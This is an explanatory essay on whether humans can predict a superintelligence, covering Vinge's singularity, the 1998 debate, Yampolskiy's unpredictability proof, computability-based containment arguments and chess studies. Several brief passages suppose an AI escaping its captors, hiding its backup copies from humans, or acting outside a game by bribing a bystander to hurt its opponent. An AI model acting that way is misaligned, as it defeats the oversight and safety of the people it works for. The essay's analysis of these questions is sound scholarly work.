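# Can Humans Predict a Superintelligence from Physical Limits Alone?

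## What is the dispute, and how did it begin?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, including science, engineering, planning and persuasion. Since the 1990s, people who write about the future of artificial intelligence have argued over how much anyone can predict about what such a system would do. Some hold that we could not understand a mind so far beyond ours, so forecasts of its behavior are guesswork. Others reply that it would face the same physical limits as everyone else, including the speed of light and finite energy and matter, and that anything pursuing a goal under those limits has to act in certain ways. If they are right, humans can predict part of what a superintelligence would do without being able to follow its reasoning.

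The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the term "superintelligence", used it for intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds". Wilks (2019) quoted the phrase in a sceptical lecture and noted that Bostrom himself concedes it is vague. The definition concerns ability alone, so someone who knows only that a system is superintelligent does not know what its goals are, how it works or who built it.

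### Goals, understanding and prediction

An agent is anything that chooses actions in order to bring something about. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. For someone saving for a flight to see her sister, the visit is the final goal and the money is an instrumental one. Her neighbour may be saving for a motorbike. An observer who knew neither plan could still guess that both want more money. Much of the case for predictability extends that guess to minds very different from human ones.

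Understanding a mind is different from predicting it. Understanding a mind means knowing what it takes into account and why that sways its decisions, while predicting it means saying beforehand what it will do and being right more often than by guessing. A dog may wait at the door at six for its owner to come home from the office, though it has no idea what an office is. A biographer may know a poet's mind intimately and still have no idea what the next poem will be.

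People can try to predict different kinds of things about the same agent. Suppose a couple hire a caterer they have never met to feed a hundred wedding guests at six o'clock. They could try to predict her exact actions, such as which knife she will pick up at ten past four, but they would almost certainly fail. They could predict the kinds of means she will use, since she will get food, a kitchen and some helpers whatever her menu. They could predict the outcome, that the guests will have eaten by eight, without knowing the recipes. Or they could predict a limit on what she can do, since no cook could thaw and roast forty frozen turkeys in one oven in ten minutes.

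A forecast like the one about the turkeys is an exclusion, a prediction that something will not happen because no agent could make it happen. The forecasts about the kitchen and the dinner are coarse predictions, which give an outcome or a class of actions without specifying the steps.

These forecasts depend on different knowledge. The exclusion holds even if the caterer is a fraud who plans to disappear with the deposit. The coarse predictions fail in that case, because a fraud would not buy food. The forecast of the outcome depends on her skill as well as her intentions, since an honest but incompetent caterer could fulfill the forecast about food and helpers and still ruin the dinner. To make the forecast about the knife, the couple would need to know nearly everything she knows and sees.

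### The opaque wall

The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge gave the sceptical side its best-known image in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He credited the core of the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still.

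Vinge added an argument about speed. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can run what-ifs in their heads instead of trying each solution in the real world. He thought that machines able to run the what-ifs even faster would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He called this event the Singularity, "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

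A little later, Vinge used his famous phrase, "an opaque wall across the future", to describe what writers of "hard" science fiction had come to feel. These writers try to write specific stories about what technology may do. They had once been able to set their most fantastic inventions millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations soon reached the unknowable. This is rather narrow evidence, because a novelist has to supply scenes, machines and conversations, which means predicting something close to exact actions. A novelist who cannot do that may still be able to say which outcomes are likely or which feats are out of reach.

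Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a mind of human quality that runs very fast. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than that, though he admitted it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and to consider whether a thousand years of living as a dog would ever add up to a human insight. The unknowability applies mostly to the strong kind, but Vinge made predictions about that kind too. He wrote that strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech allows, and might copy and merge pieces of themselves. He was more confident that a weakly superhuman mind would escape captors who thought a million times slower than it did, but this prediction was also coarse, since he did not say how it would escape.

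Later readers turned the image into a doctrine. LessWrong's wiki entry *Event Horizon Thesis*, last edited in 2012, traces to Vinge the view that the result of superintelligence will be unpredictable in a way that no other technology's results are, as though it lay behind the horizon of a black hole.

### The arguments of 1998

The dispute took its present form in the summer of 1998, largely on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition. In July, Dan Clemmensen put the sceptical case there, writing that it was impossible to assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence "that isn't precluded by the laws of physics". The economist Robin Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: The Singularity* that Clemmensen probably could not think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people had done it. Clemmensen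 answered that black holes had a literature and experts, while there was no expert to consult on the motivational psychology of superintelligences.

Hanson then offered a paper of his own as a set of mathematical predictions, from first principles, about one aspect of behaviour after the Singularity. Clemmensen (1998) called it well reasoned but said that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions". The paper assumed that a superintelligence would want to expand and that there would be more than one. Clemmensen suggested that a superintelligence might work out by introspection that all superintelligences would be motivated to merge. He objected to the premises about motive, which were not derived from physics, but did not dispute the mathematics. Eugene Leitl (1998) thought the exercise was both useless and dangerous, because it gave people the illusion that they could plan sensibly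 for such a future.

Hoping for a more disciplined argument, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the list in September.

People meant different things by "singularity". Anders Sandberg, a writer on transhumanism, had already distinguished a transformation into something completely unknowable from a "prediction horizon", a date after which things get too strange to follow. He thought the first idea was more dangerous because so many discussions stopped as soon as somebody said that nothing could be predicted.

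Bostrom's comment distinguished three claims covered by the word "singularity". "Verticality" is the claim that technological development becomes extremely fast, "Superintelligence" that somebody creates superhuman artificial intelligence, and "Unpredictability" that after a certain date nothing can be foreseen, "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics". Bostrom thought that the first two could both be true while the third was false. He regretted that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition, because this created "a mental block".

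He also pointed out that calling the Singularity unpredictable is a strong claim, because it means that nobody can know what will happen, not just that nobody does. If so, nobody would have any reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could tell what present actions would lead to. That is a reason to hope the claim is false, but it isn't evidence that it is, and Leitl seems to have been willing to accept that consequence.

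Bostrom was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space as a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Astronomers have since looked for civilisations that expand in a similar way. Bostrom also expected that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

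His most ambitious proposal was what he called the track hypothesis. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans will create the first superintelligence, and so can influence what it values.
2. A superintelligence does not change its most fundamental values merely because it is clever. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in one whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to see why anybody would build it.
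3. With its advanced technology it can make the world conform to those values.
4. Each set of values picks out an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever the values favour.
5. The influential people of the time will hold only a fairly small number of plausible values, so there is only a fairly small number of tracks, and once events are on one of them they run to its end.

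On this view, a forecaster should study the makers more than the machine. Bostrom recognised that the makers might give it unintended values by mistake. If such mistakes are common, the hypothesis is much less useful, because the list of plausible values no longer covers the values that machines end up with. He also accepted that someone who knew the winning value might be unable to compute which arrangement of matter would maximise it, or to imagine what life in that world was like. In that sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, yet people might still usefully predict much of what posthumans did.

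The physicist Michael Nielsen began with the more basic question of what it means to call an event predictable. He answered that an event is predictable when we do not assign equal probabilities to the different possible futures. Nobody was certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but anyone following it could assign a very high probability to Clinton beating Dole. By that standard, he found it ridiculous to say that nothing useful could be predicted about a world in which AI was dominant. He thought we could at least rule some things out, and proposed starting with "exclusions based upon the laws of physics".

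His leading example was special relativity. Anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into their own past, which physicists have good reason to think is impossible. He also cited a 1982 result that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Two groups derived it from facts of quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may already know enough to derive other limits that nobody has worked out. His example from computer science was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A computer can solve it in principle, but even modest cases would take more space and time than anyone could have.

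Nielsen used these cases against the view, which he called defeatist, that there is no point in trying to predict anything because new technology will achieve whatever physics permits. He argued that even if the premise is true, people have barely started the enormous job of working out what physics permits. He conceded that such physical constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and he was not sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve.

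Hal Finney (1998), another member of the list, challenged the sceptics' favourite analogy, that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. Insects probably do not understand anything, so their failure to understand people shows little. He argued that a fairer test is whether the model of the world built into an insect's behaviour works about as well for humans as for everything else the insect meets, and often it does. A butterfly keeps away from large animals, including people, which is a successful prediction at the level of detail a butterfly needs. Lice, ants and cockroaches have thrived around humans for a very long time. People might likewise foresee some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour while missing nearly all of the thought behind it.

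The argument does show that being unable to understand something doesn't mean being unable to predict it, but it is weaker as reassurance. Natural selection shaped the butterfly's caution over many generations of contact with large animals, and no human has had any contact with a superintelligence. The butterfly's caution also doesn't protect it in a field sprayed with pesticide.

Vinge partly conceded to these objections. In his replies he reduced his position to two statements, that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, on which superhumans are unknowable, but he said he had no decisive argument against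 Hanson's contention that a mind capable of general abstract thought can understand a good deal about minds more intelligent than itself. He had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with far better "intuition" working underneath. He still wanted his readers to speculate about superhumans, and wrote that if the transition were gradual, such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

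Hanson found it hard to object to the milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", and moved the debate on to timing. The phrase is easy to accept, partly because it is a claim about understanding. Someone can accept it and still hold that outcomes, kinds of means and limits can be predicted.

### What "from physical limits alone" would mean

Strictly speaking, predicting a superintelligence from physical limits alone means using only the laws of physics and what follows from them by logic and mathematics, with no assumptions about the system's goals, design or makers. Few of the forecasts made in the 1990s meet this definition.

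| Forecast | Kind of prediction | What it assumes besides physics |
|---|---|---|
| No signals faster than light (Nielsen) | Limit | Nothing |
| A fast mind escapes from slow captors (Vinge) | Outcome | It wants to get out, and the captors have left a way |
| Colonisation spreads outward at a substantial fraction of the speed of light (Bostrom) | Outcome | It has some use for distant matter, and nothing stops it |
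| Competing agents behave in economically rational ways (Bostrom) | Kinds of means | There are several of them, they compete, and they pursue their goals competently |
| The world settles into the state its makers' values favour (Bostrom) | Outcome | The makers succeed in passing on their values, and the system keeps them |

In the colonisation forecast, relativity limits how fast the wave can spread, but the prediction that there will be a wave at all depends on a belief about what superintelligences want. Clemmensen had attacked Hanson's paper on exactly this point.

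On the strict reading, the optimist claims very little that a sceptic would deny. Clemmensen exempted whatever physics precludes from his doubts, and Bostrom wrote the same exception into his definition of Unpredictability. Both sides in 1998 could accept that physics rules some things out. They disagreed about which of the remaining possibilities a superintelligence would choose, and a forecaster needs a further premise, with a defence of it, to say anything about that. Wilks presses this demand on engineering grounds. He complains that Bostrom declares future AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of the field's methods, and compares such forecasters to H. G. Wells and Jules Verne, who were sometimes right and often wrong.

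Exclusions are only as reliable as the physics behind them. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked that even those who passed through the Singularity would have to contend with the tough laws of the universe. Vinge answered that some barriers we regard as immutable may be misconceptions. Nielsen had also hedged on this point, writing that faster-than-light communication was "very likely" impossible.

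## Is a superintelligence bound to be beyond human understanding and prediction?

Vinge's strong claim was that superhuman minds are unknowable. Its defenders have argued that humans lack the concepts a better mind would use, and have offered proofs from logic and computer science that nobody can predict what such a system will do. If the argument about concepts is right, we could never understand a superintelligence, but we might still predict some of its behavior, as a dog can predict some of what its owner will do without understanding why.

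### The case for a permanent gap

Vinge suggested that humans would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand humans. A goldfish cannot form even a mistaken idea of a mortgage or wonder what one is, and teaching would not help.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. A rat's mind may be closed to something a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's to something we can grasp. McGinn thought that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that human minds are closed to it. He was not writing about machines, but if a superintelligence reasoned with concepts our minds are closed to, we could not follow its reasons even if it did its best to explain them.

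Cognitive closure, the idea that there are concepts humans cannot form, is hard to prove or refute. Nobody can give an example of such a concept, and a long failure to solve a problem is weak evidence for closure, since people failed for millennia to explain heredity before they succeeded. Even if such concepts exist, it would be odd if a superintelligence needed them for everything it did. Ordinary concepts would probably be enough for moving a lorry from one depot to another.

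The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, described a gap that does not depend on closure. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. It is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts we don't and can use them to win by methods that we would not recognize as winning even if we saw them in advance. His example is an 11th-century household trying to keep cool. The household would understand why running river water over nearby surfaces might help. They would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to keep cool, because they would not know the facts that explain why it works.

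The example convincingly shows the limits of foresight, but it also counts against the goldfish analogy. People in the 11th century had the same kind of brain as people today, and Yudkowsky specifies that nobody runs the air conditioner for them or explains it. With a working model and some lessons, a bright builder of the time could have understood it. Strong uncontainability may therefore be ordinary ignorance, which teaching can fix. That wouldn't help much if the superintelligence were working against us, because it would have no reason to teach us.

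### Hanson's and Deutsch's replies

Replying to Vinge in 1998, Hanson argued that whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, which humans are capable of. He rejected the idea that minds form a ladder on which nobody can see more than a rung or two up. Our best theories of language, logic and computation, he argued, draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. He added that individuals have limits that humanity as a whole does not, since groups already understand things and run systems that no single member could.

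The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his case comes from computing. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and Alan Turing remarked that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect such a machine. On this view, a superintelligence could have more speed and memory than we do, but it could not understand kinds of things that we are unable to understand, and people can add to their own speed and memory by building tools.

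The argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A person could work through a chess program by hand and arrive at its move without knowing why the move was good. At one step a second, a billion steps would also take nearly 32 years. Deutsch can answer that an explanation is much shorter than the computation it explains. That is often true, but nothing guarantees that a superintelligence's reasons could always be condensed into something a person could learn in a lifetime. Hanson and Deutsch give good grounds for doubting that a superintelligence would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish, but weaker grounds for thinking that we could keep up with it.

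### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess provides a small test of whether people can learn from a system that outplays them. AlphaZero, a program built at Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined its neural network and found many strong correspondences with human chess concepts, although nobody had programmed those concepts in. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't know and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

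They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers it computes for each position. AlphaZero picks its moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it chose with worse ones from the same tree. They looked for a direction that used as few of the numbers as possible and along which the chosen continuation scored higher than the worse ones at every step.

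Many of the candidate ideas were already familiar or applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, the team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated an idea, then tested it on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find the unfamiliar ones, the team checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct an idea better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

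Each grandmaster then attempted a set of puzzles based on three or four of the surviving ideas, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions for the ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
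| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 right out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle a grandmaster put his bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5, let Black attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and a few moves later that weakness made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. A grandmaster described another plan based on the same idea as "not natural".

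The sample is tiny, the puzzles before and after may have differed in difficulty, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated puzzles. Taking part may simply have led the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, though they think players of this standard are less prone to it. A more important limitation for the question of a permanent gap is that the team selected ideas that another network could learn from examples, so the experiment could not show whether AlphaZero also has ideas that nobody can teach.

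The grandmasters also gained less than full understanding. They found more of AlphaZero's moves, but the researchers had trouble saying what the puzzles for a single idea had in common. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report on another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, encode them with only 50% to 65% accuracy. The AlphaZero study is good evidence that humans can learn something from a superhuman system, at least in a game with fixed rules that people have studied for centuries, but it doesn't show how much they would still be unable to understand.

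### Yampolskiy's proof

Suppose that understanding fails altogether. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to prove that exact prediction must fail as well. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, calls an intelligent system unpredictable if even someone who knows its final goals cannot foretell its particular actions "precisely and consistently". His proof is short:

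1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.
5. So the supposition in line 1 is false, and the superintelligence is unpredictable.

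Line 1 must mean that the person can predict all the decisions, or at least all that matter. Someone who could predict only the easy ones could not match the superintelligence, and the argument would fail at line 2.

Line 2 depends on where the prediction comes from. An engineer who reads a chess computer's screen a second before an assistant moves the piece can predict every move, but the computer has worked out the moves. Line 2 also depends on which decisions she can predict. To play as well as the computer, she would have to know what it would do in her own positions, not just in somebody else's game.

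Line 3 equates making the same decisions with being equally smart. A pupil who has seen the answer sheet will give the same answers as the teacher who worked them out, but isn't as good at mathematics. The inference is sound only if the person reaches the decisions by her own thinking, across the whole range of problems the superintelligence can handle.

Line 4 is true by definition, but it compares the system with a single person. It does not cover a large team, or a team with powerful computers of its own.

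Line 5 follows if the earlier lines do, but it rules out only the assumption in line 1, that somebody can predict every decision accurately. Somebody may still predict most of them.

A repaired version of the argument works. Anyone who could work out, by her own thinking, what the system would do in every position could perform as well as the system. No human can perform that well, so no human can predict what it would do in every position. Yudkowsky gives this version for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, he argues, you could play at least as well by predicting what it would do in your place and making that move.

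The argument rules out only a set of predictions good enough to let a club player play at a grandmaster's level, which leaves room for many others. If he takes her queen with a rook and she can take the rook in return, he can be almost certain that she will. If her king is in check and she has only one legal move, he can be completely certain of it. He might foresee 35 of her 40 moves and still lose because of the other five.

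Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that unpredictability does not rule out better-than-random statistical prediction. He also calls instrumental goals "universal" and expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to converge on them, which is a prediction about every superintelligence. In a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy query the proof's definition of "superhuman" and mark it as less than rigorous. They note that the proof's form leaves room for imperfect predictions precise enough to be useful, and ask how much predictability would be enough.

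He also offers a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample. As Yudkowsky points out, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, so a superintelligence confined to the game would rarely surprise a careful ten-year-old. He adds that it must be unable to act outside the game, for example by turning its transistors into a radio, getting onto the internet and offering a bystander money to punch its opponent. Predictability therefore also depends on the agent's range of options and on how well we know the domain. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because we know the rules of chemistry and where they come from. We understand human psychology much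 less well, and people have often been surprised by the ways others found to exploit it.

### Programs that no general test can check

Other arguments for unpredictability rest on theorems from the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code, then runs for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

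Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. He proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property that some programs have and others lack, such as ever outputting a particular word. Rice's theorem covers only behavior, so it does not rule out determining other properties, such as the number of lines of code.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to safety. They imagine a test called Harm, which takes any program and its input and reports whether running the program will harm humans. They then build a program that first runs another program, in isolation from the world, and afterwards carries out a harmful action, so the harm occurs only if the other program stops. A perfect Harm test would therefore reveal whether any given program stops. Turing showed that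 no test can do this for every program, so a perfect Harm test cannot exist.

To get from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, they also assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that it takes as input a description of the world that could contain any program. They conclude that nobody can compute whether it will do harm, so nobody can guarantee its containment.

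The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers deal with particular ones. Its example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anybody can predict what this program will do, even though no general test can handle every program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER also doubts the added assumption, since a superintelligence might be able to run arbitrary programs without ever doing so. Humans can also run arbitrary programs with pencil and paper, and this ability does not make them unpredictable in principle.

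Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this, writing that the halting problem means only that any given test will fail on some programs, not that every program is unpredictable. On their account, the best test available in practice has an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. In an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues remarked that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They did not think it obvious that the same practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

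Alfonseca and colleagues define containment in a way that makes their result look stronger than it is. A control strategy counts only if it stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A cautious inspector could instead allow only programs she can prove safe. She would reject many harmless programs, but the theorem does not rule out her being right about every program she accepts. She might never be able to prove that something as complicated as a superintelligence is safe. Programmers have proved some software correct, including an operating system, but Alfonseca and colleagues point out that these methods work only for very restricted programs and inputs.

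The theorem applies to Turing's idealized computer, which has unlimited memory, while a real computer has a fixed number of bits. With a fixed program and input, a real computer must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so somebody who watched for long enough would always find out which. The theorem therefore doesn't make predicting a real machine impossible in principle. Prediction may still be hopeless in practice, because a machine can pass through a huge number of states before it stops or repeats, and a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

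The busy beaver problem shows how fast that difficulty can grow. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. In 1989 two researchers found a five-state machine that writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2016, nobody knew whether it was the five-state busy beaver, because every attempt to prove that about 40 other machines never stop had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that it was. No general method can determine, for every such machine, whether it stops, but people settled the five-state machines with arguments devised for particular cases. Nobody has yet done this for six states, where a machine found in 2010 writes more than 10^18,267 symbols before it stops.

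### Shortcuts in systems that have none

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many natural systems are computationally irreducible. The quickest way to find the state of such a system after a million steps is to work through all of them. If a superintelligence were like this, nobody could learn exactly what it would do without running it or a copy of it, and the prediction would come no sooner than the action.

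In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how much of this unpredictability remains if the forecaster gives up on exact detail. They used the simplest cellular automata, each a row of black or white cells. At every step, each cell's new color depends only on its current color and those of its two neighbors. A rule sets the new color for each of the eight possible colorings of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some rules quickly lead to a fixed pattern, while others produce what looks like random noise.

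Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a coarse version of each rule. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, threw away some of the information in each block, and searched for a rule that would run on the blocks alone. They accepted a coarse rule only if it gave the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying its output in the same way. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces a complicated, random-looking pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, a very simple rule under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbors are black. Solid black stretches therefore shrink from both ends at a steady rate. A forecaster can predict that a stretch of 90 black cells will be gone after 45 steps, whatever surrounds it, without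 computing the random-looking parts of the pattern.

Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so it may not be a counterexample to Wolfram. Rule 110 is irreducible, because it can imitate any computer. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple coarse prediction for it, which they admit is trivial. The sequence white-black-white-black-white never appears after the first row. In the terms of the wedding dinner, this is an exclusion, and we can know it for certain even though there is no shortcut to the system's exact future. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an automaton that runs rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells. The combination is irreducible, but a forecaster who ignores the rule 110 part can easily predict the rest.

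Computational irreducibility therefore does not imply that every feature of a system is unpredictable. But for some of the 240 rules, the coarse version is about as complicated as the original, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could not say whether the other 16 failed for lack of computing power or for a more fundamental reason. A forecaster also cannot choose which features will be simple. In rule 146 the simple feature is the solid black stretches, which don't help predict the color of a particular cell in the noise. A superintelligence might likewise be predictable only in ways that don't matter to us.

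Physics routinely relies on this kind of blurring. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each of roughly 10^25 molecules follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The people in the office can still be confident that the air will not all rush into one corner. Air is an easy case because no single molecule's path makes much difference to how the air behaves overall, but a single chess move can decide the game, so a forecast that is right on average may miss the deciding move.

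### Agents who predict one another

Unlike air molecules, an agent may also react to forecasts about it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Once either player detects a pattern in the other's choices, she will exploit it, which gives the other a reason to break it.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning method they use. The players do not know exactly how much their opponent values each outcome and have to learn from the opponent's past actions. When a player acts on her prediction, her action gives her opponent new information, and his response to it makes her prediction out of date.

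The result holds between equally intelligent players, so it does not depend on a gap in intelligence. It also applies only to certain games and to players with limited information. Brcic and Yampolskiy note in their survey that further restrictions on the assumptions can make the players predictable again. Someone who had designed the opponent, or could inspect how it worked, would not have to learn about it from its past actions alone. Brcic and Yampolskiy also report a related proof that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy if the people in it know the forecasting program.

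A superintelligence in conflict with humans would have good reason to make some forecasts fail, such as a forecast of where it keeps its backup copies. It would have no reason to make a forecast fail if doing so would hurt it more than being predictable. For example, a grandmaster will recapture a rook even if she learns that her opponent expects her to.

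## Can we foresee the result without foreseeing the steps?

A beginner playing a strong chess engine has little idea where it will move next, but she knows it will win. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's next action but confident of the result. The term refers to Vinge, who faced the difficulty of predicting a smarter agent's actions when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

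The online encyclopedia Arbital states that half as a rule in *Vinge's Principle*, which says that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The reasoning is the same as in the repaired version of Yampolskiy's proof. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* covers the other half. Deep Blue's programmers could not guess its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had written it to do so. As they made it stronger, they became less able to predict its next move but better able to predict the final result.

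### Forecasting the winner from ratings

Chess players have a standard way of putting numbers on the result. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past games, and the difference between two ratings predicts the average score between them, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points higher, her expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With equal ratings, D is 0 and E is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives an E of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula doesn't include openings, styles or positions, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can still use it.

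The formula predicts an average, so an expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. It also allows for upsets. *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (Ris, 2026) presents a game in which a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. If we take 2700 as a round figure for Esipenko's rating, the formula gives the weaker player less than 0.01 points per game. *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (Ris, 2026) includes a win by a player rated almost 600 points below the opponent, a gap at which the formula gives the weaker player about 0.03 points per game. Chess writers pick out these games because such results are rare, so the games are not evidence against the formula.

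### An opponent who moves at random

You can be surer of a game's result than of the moves that produce it. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You would have exactly the same expectations about either player's next move, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

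Suppose a game depends on ten positions. In each, three moves look equally good to you but only one works, so you give each move a probability of one third. RandomBlue will find all ten working moves about once in 3^10 = 59,049 games. Deep Blue will find them nearly every time, because it can calculate far enough ahead to see which move works. One third was a fair estimate for each move with both players. You can multiply your estimates to get the chance that RandomBlue plays a whole sequence, so your uncertainty about its moves carries over to the result. Multiplying gives the wrong answer for Deep Blue, because it will play whichever move works.

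You should therefore draw different conclusions from a surprising move depending on which player makes it. Deep Blue plays the move that it scores highest. If it plays one that you thought very unlikely, it has probably found something good that you missed, and you should lower your estimate of your own chances. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably picked a bad move by chance, and your chances have improved. The inference about Deep Blue depends on how accurately it scores moves. If it badly misjudged a certain kind of position, a strange move there could simply be a mistake.

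### What the forecast about Stockfish takes for granted

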